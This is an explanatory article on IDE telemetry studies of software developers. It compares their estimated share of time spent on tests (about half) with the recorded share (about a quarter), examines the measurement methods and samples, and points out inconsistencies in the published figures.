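# Developers' estimated and actual testing effort in IDE telemetry studies

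## Developer testing and the two ways of measuring it

Programmers in a series of studies between 2014 and 2017 estimated that, on average, about half of their coding time went to tests. Recordings of their work put the share at about a quarter.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands and the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany made the recordings, using add-ons for the programs in which developers write code. *Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account, covering 2,443 developers. Its figures cover one specific kind of testing, and anyone who reads "testing" more broadly will misunderstand what the half and the quarter are shares of.

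### What counts as a developer test

Many software projects contain both production code, which is the program itself, and test code, which exists only to check the production code. For example, an online shop might have a function that computes delivery charges, with free shipping for orders above 50 euros. A test could call the function with an order of 60 euros and pass only if the result is zero. The developer can rerun the test after every later change to find out whether the change broke something that used to work.

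Beller and colleagues use "developer test" to mean a test that a developer writes as code. It may check a single function or class (a unit test), several parts working together (an integration test) or the whole program (a system test). Java developers commonly write such tests with JUnit, a framework that runs them and reports which ones failed. The term excludes manual testing, the work of specialist testers and tests that tools generate automatically.

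Developers usually write both kinds of code in an integrated development environment (IDE), a program for reading, editing, running and debugging code. The studies covered four IDEs: Eclipse, IntelliJ and Android Studio for Java, and Visual Studio for C#. In all four, a developer can run one or more tests without leaving the editor and see the results on the same screen.

Tests can also run outside the IDE, on a continuous integration (CI) server, a machine that builds the project and runs its tests whenever someone submits a change. Beller's doctoral dissertation, *An Empirical Evaluation of Feedback-Driven Software Development* (2018), distinguishes local testing in the IDE from remote testing on the server. Remote testing is slower, taking around 20 minutes on average, but it typically runs every test in the project, while a developer in an IDE mostly runs only one. Some teams depend almost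 entirely on remote testing. Beller and colleagues describe the developers of Eclipse's user interface, whose tests would make their computers unusable while running. These developers submit untested changes to a review tool, and the changes enter the main code only if the tests pass on the server. A recording of such a developer's IDE might contain no test runs, even though the server had tested every change.

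Running a test is also different from working on one. A run mostly takes machine time, and in the largest round of data, half of all runs in the IDE finished within half a second. Writing a test takes the developer's time, because they have to decide what the program should do, prepare example data, and update the test when the program's intended behavior changes. The studies' time figures count reading and typing in test files but leave out the duration of test runs, on the grounds that developers can usually keep working while tests run. A developer who runs old tests fifty times a day without opening a test file therefore has a measured testing share of zero. The quarter measures work on tests and is a poor guide to how often developers checked that their code worked.

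### The belief that testing takes half the time

How much to test and when to stop are old questions in software development, and twelve companies called them pressing in a 2006 survey. The usual starting point for an answer was a claim that textbooks and papers attribute to Frederick Brooks, that testing takes half of development time. *How (Much) Do Developers Test?* (Beller, Gousios and Zaidman), the first paper of the series, asked whether this was still true and whether it had ever been. *When, How, and Why Developers (Do Not) Test in Their IDEs* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2015) gave it as the main example of a belief that researchers share and rarely question.

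In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about why software projects run late, Brooks (1975) gave managers a rule of thumb for dividing up a schedule: a third for planning, a sixth for coding, a quarter for component tests and early system tests, and a quarter for testing the system once all its components are available. Brooks also examined projects with conventional schedules and found that few had planned to spend half of the schedule on testing, but most ended up doing so.

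Brooks's rule covers the schedule of a whole project, including the time of people who never write code. His half for testing also includes "debugging of completed code", and a programmer looking for a bug spends much of that time reading production files, which the IDE studies count as production work. Brooks's total also includes planning, which the IDE measure leaves out. Without planning, testing takes up three quarters of his schedule, because he gives half of the total to testing and a sixth to coding. A team that followed the rule exactly would therefore not necessarily show 50 percent testing in an IDE recording.

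Beller and colleagues concede part of this in the 2019 paper, noting that Brooks's numbers cover the entire development and not only the software developers. The first paper overstated what the comparison could show by presenting its measurements as a clear contradiction of Brooks. The studies can, however, check the popular belief that "testing takes 50 percent of your time", a claim about individual programmers' working hours that developed over the decades from a remark about project schedules. Andy Zaidman, a co-author of all three papers, suggested in a 2022 talk for Never Work in Theory, a series on software engineering research, that the profession may be passing on folklore.

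### Asking people and recording them

Asking developers is the obvious way to find out how they spend their time. It takes little effort, and in principle their answers can cover everything they do, including thinking, sketching on a whiteboard and trying the program out by hand. They can also explain their behaviour. For the master's thesis *Measuring time distribution of engineering test and production code*, Willems (2013) piloted the Delft recording tool on nine developers and then interviewed them. At one company, where the tool had registered very little work on tests, the developers explained that the rules on testing were vague and that their supervisor would not object to missing tests, which a recording could not have shown.

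Willems nonetheless rejected questionnaires as the main instrument. A developer accounting for a day's work may forget a coffee break or time spent helping a colleague, and the answers are subjective. Filling in a form every evening is also a burden, so people may decline to take part. In larger surveys, respondents may not all mean the same thing by "testing", and if they are anonymous, researchers have little way of telling who answered carefully.

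The alternative is telemetry, the automatic recording of what a person does in a program. TU Delft's *Humans of Electrical Engineering, Mathematics and Computer Science* quotes Beller using the word for WatchDog, the Delft add-on. WatchDog records when a developer opens a file, types in it or runs a test, and it stores the start and end of each activity, so the data don't depend on the developer's memory.

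Time sheets can record the hours of a separate test team, but they would not work for programmers who may switch between test code and production code from one minute to the next. Beller and colleagues argue that the two kinds of work are too intertwined for traditional time measurement. They also considered observing developers directly, which is practical for a handful of people but not for hundreds. Many earlier researchers had studied the change histories in projects' code repositories, which contain the finished result of each piece of work but don't accurately record how long it took.

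IDE telemetry also misses changes that the developer makes in another editor, tests started from the command line and conversations about what to test. Even inside the IDE, the add-on has to infer what the developer is doing. Willems gives the example of a developer who stares at the screen trying to understand a difficult algorithm. Without scrolling or cursor movement, the tool soon counts the developer as having stopped reading. People may also behave differently because they know they are being recorded.

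Beller and colleagues answer the objection about unrecorded work by saying that they need only a ratio, and that the missing hours do not affect it if thinking and planning divide between tests and production code in the same way as reading and typing do. They add that they have no indication that designing tests takes more whiteboard time than designing production code. This assumption may well be right, but it cannot be checked against the recordings. They would overstate the share of time spent on testing for a developer who plans the program at length on paper and then types the tests straight in, and understate it for someone with the opposite habit.

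A sample *WatchDog Report* from TestRoots, the Delft project behind the tool, gives both an estimated and a measured testing share for a single software project with 407 hours of recording. The estimated testing share comes from a survey question, where the developer predicted that 30 percent of the work would go to testing. The measured testing share was 17 percent, calculated as the time spent reading and typing in test files divided by the time spent doing so in test and production files together.

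### Three kinds of statement about testing

Developers make several kinds of statements about testing, and the errors in them differ, so this gap doesn't show that their statements about testing are unreliable in general.

An effort estimate is a developer's statement of how much testing they do overall, such as "I spend about half my time on tests." To get it right, they would have to add up thousands of short stretches of work over weeks or months. Hardly anyone does this, so even an honest developer with an ordinary sense of time could easily be off by a factor of two.

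"This project has JUnit tests" is a practice claim, a statement that a project or a person works in a certain way. The difficulty is more in defining the claim than in arithmetic, since it is unclear whether a project has tests if nobody has opened them for a year. The answer also depends on the record used. A search of the project's files would show whether tests exist, while an IDE recording can show only whether the developer worked with them during the study. Beller and colleagues acknowledge that a repository analysis might find tests in projects where they had observed none.

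A verification claim is a statement that a particular change was tested and works, for example "I ran the tests after fixing the login page, and everything passes." It concerns a single recent event, so a poor sense of time hardly affects its accuracy. It may still be false, because the developer may have run the tests before the final edit, run only one of them, or skipped them in the belief that such a small change could not break anything. Even if all the tests passed, the change may not work, because the tests may never run the changed code. Checking the claim requires a record of a test run after the last edit, including its result, and some knowledge of what the tests cover.

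The IDE studies gathered effort estimates and claims about testing practice in a short survey that developers filled in when they installed the tool. The researchers did not ask anyone whether they had tested a particular change, so the data contain no error rate for such claims. A developer who believes that testing takes half the day, when it takes a quarter, may still be right about having run the tests before lunch, and someone who keeps an accurate account of hours may still call an untested change tested.

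The incentives differ as well. Little depends on what a developer enters in a survey form, whereas a colleague may act on a verification claim within minutes, and a CI server may expose a false one soon afterwards. This could make developers more careful about what they claim, though pressure to finish the work could make them less careful. Beller and colleagues conclude from their results that researchers should hesitate to trust survey answers they have not checked against other data, especially when they do not know the respondents. That is a good reason to look for records behind verification claims too, but only evidence about those claims can show how often they are false.

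### The three rounds of data

After the pilot with nine developers, the researchers collected data in three rounds. The first round covered students on a software engineering course at Delft. The second covered industry and open-source developers who used Eclipse. Beller and colleagues say it lasted five months, but the dates they give, 1 November 2014 to 1 March 2015, span four. The third round added the other IDEs and C#. It excludes the students but includes the data from the second round's 416 developers, so its agreement with the second round is not fully independent confirmation.

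| Participants | Recording period | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 40 students | One 10-week course | 2015 |
| 416 developers | Five months, to 1 March 2015 | 2015 |
| 2,443 developers | 2.5 years, 15 September 2014 to 1 March 2017 | Online 2017, in print 2019 |

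## How an IDE plugin turns activity into testing time

The measurements in all three rounds come from IDE plugins. WatchDog supplied the Java data, and FeedBaG++, which the Darmstadt team had built for other research, supplied the C# data. Both plugins record small actions such as scrolling and typing. They don't measure testing time directly, so the researchers had to make several decisions to turn these actions into the percentage of time spent testing.

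### From editor events to intervals

When the IDE starts, WatchDog sets up listeners, pieces of code that run every time the user opens a file, scrolls, clicks or types. Each action produces an event. WatchDog then groups consecutive events into intervals, according to *WatchDog For IntelliJ* (Levaja, 2016), a master's thesis on extending the plugin to a second IDE.

An interval is a stretch of one kind of activity. For example, if a developer opens a file and scrolls through it for 40 seconds before typing, WatchDog stores a 40-second reading interval and then begins a typing interval. Reading and typing intervals never overlap, so the researchers can add them up without counting any time twice. Test runs have their own intervals, which include the result and duration.

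Each reading or typing interval also includes the file's length, whether it is test or production code, and a scrambled version of its name that lets the researchers recognize the same file later without learning its real name. The plugin stores the intervals on the developer's computer, so developers can work offline, and sends them to the researchers' server when it can.

The hardest part is deciding when an activity has ended, because a plugin cannot detect whether anyone is at the desk. WatchDog closes a reading or typing interval after 16 seconds without activity, or at once if the developer switches to another file or program. Willems had settled on about 15 seconds for the first prototype after trying different values with three students. A longer timeout would count more breaks as work, while a shorter one would split a single spell of reading into several intervals. Willems conceded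 that no value is right for everyone, but Beller and colleagues note that roughly 15 seconds is standard for such plugins.

FeedBaG++, by contrast, records nearly every action in Visual Studio and keeps the events on the developer's machine until the developer agrees to upload them, according to *FeedBaG*, a paper by Amann, Proksch and Nadi on an earlier version. Developers can review and delete events but cannot alter them. Amann and colleagues thought developers were very unlikely to systematically pick out individual events to delete from such a large stream, and expected them to delete whole days if they deleted anything.

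The uploaded data consists of raw events, so the researchers converted them into intervals using rules modeled on WatchDog's. Opening a file or bringing it to the front begins a reading interval, edits become typing intervals, and the same inactivity limit applies. The researchers also had to correct for project structure, because a Java project often holds both production code and tests, while in Visual Studio the two are usually in separate projects. Without this correction, one piece of software would have appeared as two projects, one of them apparently without tests.

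### Which files count as tests

WatchDog classifies a Java file as a test if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It imports JUnit and contains at least one test method, which the plugin recognizes by the marker "@Test" or by the method's name.
- It uses another common testing framework, such as Mockito or PowerMock.
- Its file name contains "Test".
- The path of folders leading to it contains "test", in upper or lower case.

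Any Java file that meets none of the conditions counts as production code. FeedBaG++ applies equivalent rules to C#, with frameworks such as NUnit in place of JUnit.

The prototype was stricter and required both the JUnit import and the marker. Willems did not rely on file names, because a programmer might create a file called "Test.java" just to see whether a new project runs. The later rules also count helper classes and tests that the IDE cannot run as test code. Many of these sit in a dedicated test folder and would otherwise have counted as production code.

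This definition also produces more false positives. Taken literally, the folder rule would count a production file as a test if it were in a folder called "latest". Beller and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that their definition probably overestimates the number of tests. These errors raise the measured share of testing time, so they cannot explain why that share was lower than developers' estimates.

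Other errors can lower the measured testing time. The plugin labels any file that is not Java code as "unknown" and leaves out the time spent in it, even if the file contains test data. One of the nine developers in Willems's pilot reported spending a significant amount of time on test data in XML, a text format for structured information, but none of that time appeared in the recording. Willems suspected that the developer had written the data outside Eclipse, but the prototype would not have counted the work as testing even if it had been done in Eclipse.

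### The formula and a worked example

Written as a formula:

measured testing share = (reading time in test files + typing time in test files) ÷ (reading and typing time in test files + reading and typing time in production files)

Suppose a developer at an online shop spends an hour raising the threshold for free shipping from 50 to 60 euros. The invented session below ignores the few seconds before the timeout takes effect.

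| Activity | Minutes | Treatment in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the code for delivery charges | 9 | Production |
| Changes that code | 6 | Production |
| Reads the existing tests | 4 | Test |
| Updates the tests and adds a new one | 5 | Test |
| Runs the tests and waits for the result | 1 | Left out |
| Rereads the delivery code to find out why a test failed | 12 | Production |
| Edits an XML settings file | 3 | Left out, unknown file type |
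| Looks something up in a web browser | 7 | Left out, IDE not in front |
| Places trial orders in the shop by hand | 8 | Left out, IDE not in front |
| Thinks about rounding without touching the computer | 5 | Left out, inactive |

Test files account for 4 + 5 = 9 minutes and production files for 9 + 6 + 12 = 27. Under the studies' definition, the measured testing share is 9 ÷ 36, or 25 percent, and the remaining 24 minutes of the hour don't affect it. Counting the trial orders as testing would raise the share to 17 ÷ 44, or 39 percent. Also counting the search for the cause of the failed test would raise it to 66 percent.

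The formula ignores run time, so the share is the same whether or not the log includes tests that the developer starts from the command line. Leaving out run time makes little difference overall. The 70,951 test runs in the third round lasted 107 seconds on average, or about 2,100 hours in total. This is less than 1 percent of the roughly 285,000 hours of recorded work, though it would be a larger part of the time developers spent reading or typing. The omission could matter more for individuals with slow tests. In Visual Studio, nearly a third of runs took longer than a minute.

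The loss of thinking time is harder to assess. Amann and colleagues had earlier used FeedBaG to record 6,355 hours of work at a company, and found that the time developers spent moving around the code correlated strongly with short periods of inactivity. They interpreted these pauses as developers trying to understand the code. If so, an inactivity timeout removes some real work as well as breaks. As with other unrecorded work, this would distort testing's share of the total only if testing and other work lost different proportions of their time.

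### Who took part

The table below breaks down the data from the third round. A session starts when the IDE opens and ends when the user closes it or the computer goes to sleep.

| Data | Users | Projects | Sessions | Developer-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | 2,200 | 2,695 | 66,623 | 146.2 |
| IntelliJ | 117 | 212 | 5,511 | 3.9 |
| Android Studio | 71 | 178 | 2,717 | 1.0 |
| Visual Studio | 55 | 423 | 2,259 | 9.7 |
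| All | 2,443 | 3,508 | 77,110 | 161 |
| Normalised sample | 181 | 434 | 15,928 | 33.9 |

A developer-year here is 1,770 hours, the average annual working time in OECD countries. The figure of 161 years probably overstates how much programming Beller and colleagues observed, because in the 2015 paper they counted all the time Eclipse was open, including any time it sat unused behind other windows. *How to Catch ’Em All* (Beller, Levaja and colleagues, 2016) reproduces a project report in which WatchDog users were actively working, on average, for 40 percent of the time the IDE was open.

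The participants came from 118 countries, and 69 percent had less than three years' programming experience. Ninety percent used Eclipse, so the overall results mostly describe Eclipse users. The results for Android Studio and Visual Studio come from a few dozen people each.

At least in the second round, a "project" in these data also covers only one person's work, because users could not share projects. A developer whose colleague writes all the tests might therefore have a measured testing share of zero, even if the software is well tested.

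Beller and colleagues first advertised WatchDog through its website, Twitter and Facebook, but gained only two users. They attributed the low turnout to privacy concerns, the growing popularity of other IDEs and the lack of any immediate benefit for the user. They then added a display of the developer's own recent testing statistics, and later raffled prizes, wrote for developer magazines, spoke at conferences and contacted 16,058 Java developers on GitHub.

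How the researchers recruited users probably affected the results. They promoted WatchDog mainly for its testing reports, which would appeal most to people who already care about testing, whereas they promoted FeedBaG++ for its help with code completion. The statistics display might also have encouraged users to test more, but only 192 of the 2,200 Eclipse users ever opened it, in about 1 percent of the sessions where they could have.

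Beller and colleagues conclude that all such biases lead them to overestimate how much developers normally test, even though their figures are already low. This is plausible for the biases they discuss, but the many beginners in the data may have lowered the figures if people test more as they gain experience. The participants also volunteered, and nobody knows how they differ from programmers in general.

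### The normalised sample

Beller and colleagues say in one place that 10 percent of users contributed 80 percent of the data, and in another that 80 percent of the intervals came from 378 users, which would be 15 percent. On either figure, a few heavy users could dominate any total of hours. Averages per user or per project have the opposite problem, because they count someone who tried the plugin for an afternoon as much as someone who kept it for two years.

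To deal with both, the researchers drew a normalised sample. They ranked users by number of sessions and kept the top users who together accounted for 80 percent of all sessions, which left 181 people with at least 88 sessions each. They then picked 88 sessions at random from each person, so that everyone had equal weight, for a total of 15,928 sessions. They sampled whole sessions instead of single intervals because some analyses, such as the one for test-driven development, depend on the order of events.

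The normalised sample is fairer to individuals but less typical of the participants as a group. People with at least seven years' experience make up 32 percent of it, compared with 13 percent of all users, and it excludes everyone who soon gave up on the plugin. Beller and colleagues point out that any such cut-off is partly arbitrary, so they rely mainly on the full data and report the normalised sample where its results clearly differ.

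### Checking the instrument, and an error in the analysis

Willems tested the prototype against direct observation. Two students each programmed for 45 minutes while software recorded their screens and an observer noted every interruption. Willems then built a list of intervals by hand and compared it with WatchDog's. For one student, 3 of the 27 intervals differed by more than a few seconds. In two, the student had looked at a phone, and the plugin registered the break only when the timeout ran out. In the third, the observer had missed a short interval that WatchDog had recorded. The other student's session gave similar results.

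This is good evidence that the basic method works, but it covers only an hour and a half of programming by two students, with a version of WatchDog the researchers later rebuilt. For the later versions, they staged short sessions on Windows, Linux and macOS, repeated them in different IDEs and checked that the results were comparable. The Eclipse and IntelliJ plugins share most of their code, which reduces the risk that they measure the same behavior differently. A professional tester also examined WatchDog, and the team wrote automated tests for the conversion of FeedBaG++ events.

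None of this prevented a mistake in the 2015 paper. Beller and colleagues reported, as one of their main conclusions, that immediately after a test fails, developers first read production code in over 60 percent of cases and test code in 17 percent. While preparing the 2019 paper, the researchers discovered that their analysis code had swapped the labels for reading test code and reading production code. In the corrected result, developers turn first to the test in about half of all cases and to the production code in about 20 percent.

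The plugin recorded the developers' behavior correctly, but the researchers made an error when they summarized it. The wrong result was easy to believe, since a failing test often does point to a fault in the production code, and it went uncorrected for about two years. Beller and colleagues traced the bug to the analysis of this one question, so it should not have affected the measured share of time spent testing, but the same kind of error in that calculation would have turned a quarter into three quarters.

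The two papers also differ on how much of developers' time went to reading, and there is no published explanation for the difference. In the 2015 paper, reading made up 67 percent of the time developers spent in production files and 77 percent of the time they spent in tests. In the 2019 paper, both figures were about 97 percent. Such a large jump suggests a change in how the software separated reading from typing. The testing share includes both, so it would stay the same if minutes moved from one to the other within the same file.

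## How far estimated testing time exceeded measured time

In all three rounds, the average estimated testing share was 14 to 23 percentage points higher than the average measured share, depending on the round and on how the researchers combined results from different projects.

### Difference and ratio

There are two simple ways to state the gap:

difference = estimated testing share − measured testing share

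ratio = estimated testing share ÷ measured testing share

In the largest round, the average estimate was 49 percent and the average measurement was 28 percent. The estimate was therefore 21 percentage points higher, or 1.75 times the measurement. At those rates, a developer who spends 30 hours a week reading and typing code would expect to spend 14.7 hours on tests but would actually spend 8.4, a difference of 6.3 hours.

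The same difference in percentage points is a larger relative error for someone who tests less. A software quality consultant quoted by Beller and colleagues estimated testing time at 20 percent and measured it at 6 percent. In the sample project from TestRoots, the figures were 30 and 17 percent. The differences are almost identical, at 14 and 13 points, but the consultant's estimate was 3.3 times the measured figure, compared with 1.8 times in the sample project.

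A ratio can make a small error look large. For example, a developer who estimates 4 percent when the measured share is 1 percent is off by a factor of four, but in a 30-hour week this is less than an hour. The ratio also depends on which activity it describes. Developers who estimate their testing share at 49 percent when it is measured at 28 percent overestimate testing by a factor of 1.75, but they underestimate their work on production code by only 29 percent (51 percent estimated, 72 percent measured). For a project with no measured work on tests, the ratio is undefined because the divisor is zero. The published ratios are therefore one average divided by another, not averages of individual developers' ratios.

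Averages can hide large individual errors. If one developer overestimates by 40 points and another underestimates by 40, their errors average to zero.

### The students

The students at Delft overestimated their testing time by the largest ratio. Beller and colleagues asked 165 participants in a software engineering course to install WatchDog, and analyzed data from 40 of them, who worked on 24 projects. On average, the students estimated that they spent 27 percent of their time on testing, three times the measured average of 9 percent.

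Most students worked on tests even less than the average suggests. The median measured share was 4 percent, and a few projects with a lot of test work pulled up the mean. Beller and colleagues summarize the median as half of the students spending 4 percent of their time or less on tests, but it is strictly a median of projects, because they calculated one figure for each project. The median estimate was 25 percent, more than six times the measured median.

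A low share doesn't necessarily mean the students' programs were poorly tested. The course required tests that ran at least 75 percent of the program's statements, and the researchers concluded that students could apparently reach this target by spending less than a tenth of their time on testing.

Beller and colleagues also suggested that students who test a lot, or not at all, easily recognize this about themselves. They based this on the extremes of the estimates and measurements, which looked fairly similar. The 5th percentile was 10 percent for the estimates and 0 for the measurements, and the 95th percentile was 44 percent for the estimates and 34 percent for the measurements. However, they calculated these percentiles separately, so the high estimates and the high measurements may come from different projects. The figures would be the same if the students who estimated 44 percent had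 never opened a test file. To support the suggestion, they would need to compare each estimate with the measurement for the same project.

### The professional rounds

There are two figures for the gap among the 416 Eclipse developers in the second round, and the better-known one is larger. When every project counts equally, the average estimate was 37 percent and the average measured share was 23 percent, according to a table in Levaja's thesis. The difference is 14 points, and the ratio is 1.6.

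Beller and colleagues also pooled the data by adding up the recorded hours from all projects before calculating the share spent on testing, so projects with more recorded hours counted for more. They weighted each developer's estimate by the recorded time on the project. The pooled estimate was 48 percent and the measured share was 25 percent, a difference of 23 percentage points and a ratio of 1.9. These figures are the basis for the 2015 paper's conclusion that developers spend a quarter of their time on tests but think they spend half.

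Weighting by hours raised the measured share by only 2 points, but the estimated share by 11. The developers with the most recorded time in this round must therefore have given higher estimates than the others without doing much more testing, so the gap was widest among them.

In the 2019 paper, Beller and colleagues report that testing's share of time averaged 49 percent per project by developers' estimates and 28 percent when measured. Both the 2015 and 2019 papers describe the measured share as "a quarter" and the estimated share as "half", but the 2015 paper pools hours across projects, while the 2019 paper averages the projects' percentages. The reported per-project gap grew from 14 percentage points in 2015 to 21 in 2019.

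| Data | Averaging | Estimated | Measured | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Per project | 27% | 9% | 18 points | 3.0 |
| 416 developers | Per project | 37% | 23% | 14 points | 1.6 |
| 416 developers | Pooled | 48% | 25% | 23 points | 1.9 |
| 2,443 developers | Per project | 49% | 28% | 21 points | 1.75 |
| 2,443 developers | Pooled | Not reported | 11% | – | – |
| Normalised sample | Equal sessions per user | Not reported | 26.2% | – | – |

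Beller and colleagues conclude that professional developers have a better understanding of how much they test than students do. This fits the ratios, since professionals overestimated by a factor of 1.75 and students by a factor of three. In percentage points, however, the students were slightly closer, with an error of 18 points compared with 21 for the professionals. The students' ratio is so high mainly because they did so little testing.

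WatchDog also produced project reports for its users. In the example that Beller and colleagues printed in 2016, users estimated on average that testing took 67 percent of their time, while the measured average was 10 percent. That estimate is far above anything in the research papers. The labels for testing and production code may have been swapped, because the report gives 32 percent as the average estimate for production code, which is much closer to the 37 percent estimated for testing in the second round. This is only a guess, but the 67 percent is not a sound basis for any conclusion about the gap.

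### The breakdown by IDE

The overestimate in the largest round comes from Eclipse users. The table below compares the four IDEs. A positive difference means developers overestimated their testing time.

| IDE | Estimated, per project | Measured, per project | Difference | Measured, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse | 44% | 27% | +17 points | 10.7% |
| IntelliJ | 36% | 38% | −2 points | 1.5% |
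| Android Studio | 27% | 51% | −23 points | 16.0% |
| Visual Studio | None | 27% | – | 40.0% |
| Reported total | 49% | 28% | +21 points | 11% |

There are no estimates for Visual Studio because FeedBaG++ didn't include a comparable survey.

IntelliJ users were almost exactly right on average because their overestimates and underestimates canceled out, so the average is a poor measure of how well individuals knew their own habits. Only 67 IntelliJ projects had estimates to compare, and their errors were spread fairly evenly from an underestimate of 40 points to an overestimate of 50, with no cluster around zero.

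Levaja found a similar result in an earlier study of 33 IntelliJ users with 48 projects. The users estimated that they spent 36 percent of their time per project on testing, and the measured share was 40 percent. Levaja concluded that they were more aware of their testing habits than Eclipse users, but the wide scatter in the later data makes this doubtful. The two results are also not independent, because the IntelliJ recording period in the 2019 paper includes the five months that Levaja studied. Levaja's participants could also register anonymously without answering the survey, so some of the 48 projects had no estimate.

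Android Studio users underestimated their testing by 23 percentage points. Their measured testing share averaged 51 percent per project, the highest of any group. Beller and colleagues suggest that the share may be high because Android's tools make it easy to write tests, or because the sample is too small. The comparison included only 20 Android Studio projects, so changing one project from no testing to nothing but testing would move the average by 5 points.

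These two groups are too small to show that IntelliJ or Android Studio users generally estimate their testing time accurately or underestimate it. But the overestimate varied between IDEs, and almost all the evidence for it comes from Eclipse.

### Why the headline estimate does not fit

The estimated shares in the table can't average to 49 percent, because any weighted average of 44, 36 and 27 must lie between 27 and 44. Since Eclipse supplied most of the projects, the combined figure should be slightly below 44 percent.

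Visual Studio users gave no estimates, so they cannot account for the missing points. Even if all of them had, and every registered project counted equally, their estimates would have had to average about 97 percent to raise the total to 49. The measured shares, by contrast, average about 29 percent when weighted by the number of registered projects in each IDE, close to the reported 28.

Beller and colleagues discuss the unusually high measured share in Android Studio, but they don't mention that the estimates are inconsistent. Elsewhere in the paper, they report that the survey answers had a mean of 49.5 percent and a median of 50 percent. The 49 percent may therefore come from everyone who answered the survey, including people who supplied too little data for a comparison, while the figures by IDE cover only projects with both an estimate and a measurement.

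The researchers may instead have weighted the estimates by recorded hours, as they had for the 48 percent in 2015. The headline would then compare an hour-weighted estimate with a measurement that counts every project equally. The matching measurement would be the pooled 11 percent, and the gap would be 38 points instead of 21. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, or whether the 49 percent is a mistake.

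The Eclipse figures avoid this problem. Developers estimated that testing took 44 percent of their time and the measured share was 27 percent, a ratio of 1.6. The difference of 17 points matches the one the researchers report for individual projects. Including IntelliJ and Android Studio would reduce the gap to at most 16 points, because the combined estimate is at most 44 percent and the measured share is 28 percent. The ratio would still be about 1.6.

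This ratio also matches the per-project ratio from the second round, where Eclipse users estimated 37 percent and the measured figure was 23 percent. Although the two rounds share some of their data, an overestimate of about 60 percent has better support than the "nearly twofold" overestimate in the 2019 paper. The error is still substantial. A developer with typical Eclipse figures would expect to do 13 hours of test work in a 30-hour week but actually do 8.

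### Why the same data also give 11 percent

When Beller and colleagues pooled all reading and typing time in the third round, the measured testing share fell from 28 to 11 percent. An invented example with two projects shows how this can happen:

| Project | Recorded hours | Measured testing share | Hours on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| B | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| Average of the two shares | – | 28% | – |
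| Pooled | 102 | 5.9% | 6.02 |

Both calculations are correct. The average of 28 percent gives the two-hour Project B the same weight as the 100-hour Project A. The pooled figure of about 6 percent is close to Project A's share because Project B adds so few hours.

The real data must follow the same pattern on a larger scale, with testing making up a smaller share of the work in the projects with the most recorded hours. The difference is largest for IntelliJ, where that share drops from 38 percent per project to 1.5 percent of pooled hours. In Visual Studio, the share rises from 27 percent per project to 40 percent of pooled hours, so the projects with the most recorded hours there had above-average shares of test work.

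Beller and colleagues call these differences implausibly large, and the IntelliJ figure looks suspicious. In Levaja's five months of data, the IDE was open for 847 hours and the pooled testing share was 36 percent. The full IntelliJ data in the 2019 paper cover 3.9 developer-years, or about 6,900 hours, with a pooled share of 1.5 percent. If reading and typing took up a similar part of the time the IDE was open in both datasets, Levaja's five months alone would contain about three times as many hours of test work as the complete data. Either developers' activity changed a great deal, or the two studies filtered or processed the data differently.

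In the second round, the two methods gave similar measured shares, 23 percent per project and 25 percent pooled. The large drop came with the data the researchers added later.

In the normalised sample, which gives the 181 most active users equal weight, the average testing share was 26.2 percent, so heavy users as a group did not test unusually little. The 11 percent is more likely due to a few of them recording a very large number of hours with hardly any test work.

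### Which figure to use

The pooled 11 percent is the share of all recorded reading and typing that went to tests. This kind of figure would help a company that had recorded its whole team work out what testing costs, because it gives longer projects more weight. In the IDE studies, however, a few heavy users dominate the total, so the figure does not show that software developers in general spend 11 percent of their time on tests.

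The per-project average of 28 percent is better for comparison with the estimates, because developers estimated each project separately. Its weakness is that a short recording counts as much as a long one. In a very short recording, the testing share can easily be 0 or 100 percent, depending on what the developer was doing that day.

The 26.2 percent from the normalised sample is the best published figure for the share of their time that regular users of these IDEs spend on testing. However, Beller and colleagues report no average estimate for these 181 people, so the sample cannot show how far they overestimated.

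None of these figures describes a typical project. In more than half of the projects in the third round, the plugins recorded no work on tests. If the average of 28 percent includes those projects, the median is zero and the remaining projects must have averaged about 65 percent. The students' results were similarly uneven, with a median less than half the mean. Beller and colleagues don't report a median measured share for the professionals, although it would have shown how few projects were near a quarter.

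For the same reason, the average gap is a poor correction for any one person's estimate. Subtracting 17 points from every developer's estimate would make the Eclipse average match the recordings, but it would also make accurate estimates wrong and increase the error for everyone who had guessed too low. For the IntelliJ users, it would raise the average error from 2 points to 19.

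## Possible causes of the gap between estimate and log

Developers may have overestimated their testing because they misjudged their own work. The gap could also come from how the researchers asked the survey question, from test work that the plugins missed, or from testing plans that developers didn't carry out. Beller and colleagues discuss several possible causes but ran no experiment to separate them. A reader can still work out what would have to be true for each explanation to account for the best-supported figure, the 17-point gap between the Eclipse users' average estimate of 44 percent and their measured share of 27 percent.

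### The slider that started at 50 percent

Developers estimated how they divided their effort between production code and tests using a slider. It started at 50 percent, and the median answer was also 50 percent. Beller and colleagues acknowledge that the starting position could be one reason for this result. This would be anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. *What we do and don't know about software development effort estimation*, an article summary on AcaWiki, advises estimators to avoid misleading and irrelevant information, and a preset slider position is information of that kind.

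Users had to move the slider before they could continue, so they could not skip the question. However, a user in a hurry could still nudge the slider and leave it near the middle.

The slider would need a very strong effect to explain the whole Eclipse gap. If every user would otherwise have answered 27 percent, about three quarters of them would have had to answer 50 because of the slider to raise the average to 44. If the slider moved everyone's answer a third of the way from 27 to 50, it would account for about 8 of the 17 points.

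The slider's starting position did not by itself determine the answers, since users of IntelliJ and Android Studio registered through the same family of plugins and gave lower average estimates. In Android Studio, the starting position should have made estimates more accurate, because the measured share was 51 percent, almost exactly where the slider started. The average estimate there was 27 percent.

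Some developers may also have chosen 50 percent because it is a round number or because it matches the popular belief about testing. A median of 50 percent is consistent with any of these influences. The slider's starting position probably accounts for some of the gap, but estimating how much would require answers from people who saw a different one.

### Forecast or recollection

The papers describe the survey question in two ways. In one passage of the 2019 paper, developers state how much time they think they spend on testing, and Zaidman also put the question in the present tense in the talk for Never Work in Theory. In the 2016 paper on the tool, Beller and colleagues describe an imaginary user who estimates the time she "would spend" on testing. Developers answered the question when they registered a project, before the plugin had recorded any of their work on it. Their answer can only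 be a forecast if the project was just beginning, but it could be a forecast, a recollection or a mixture if the project had been running for years.

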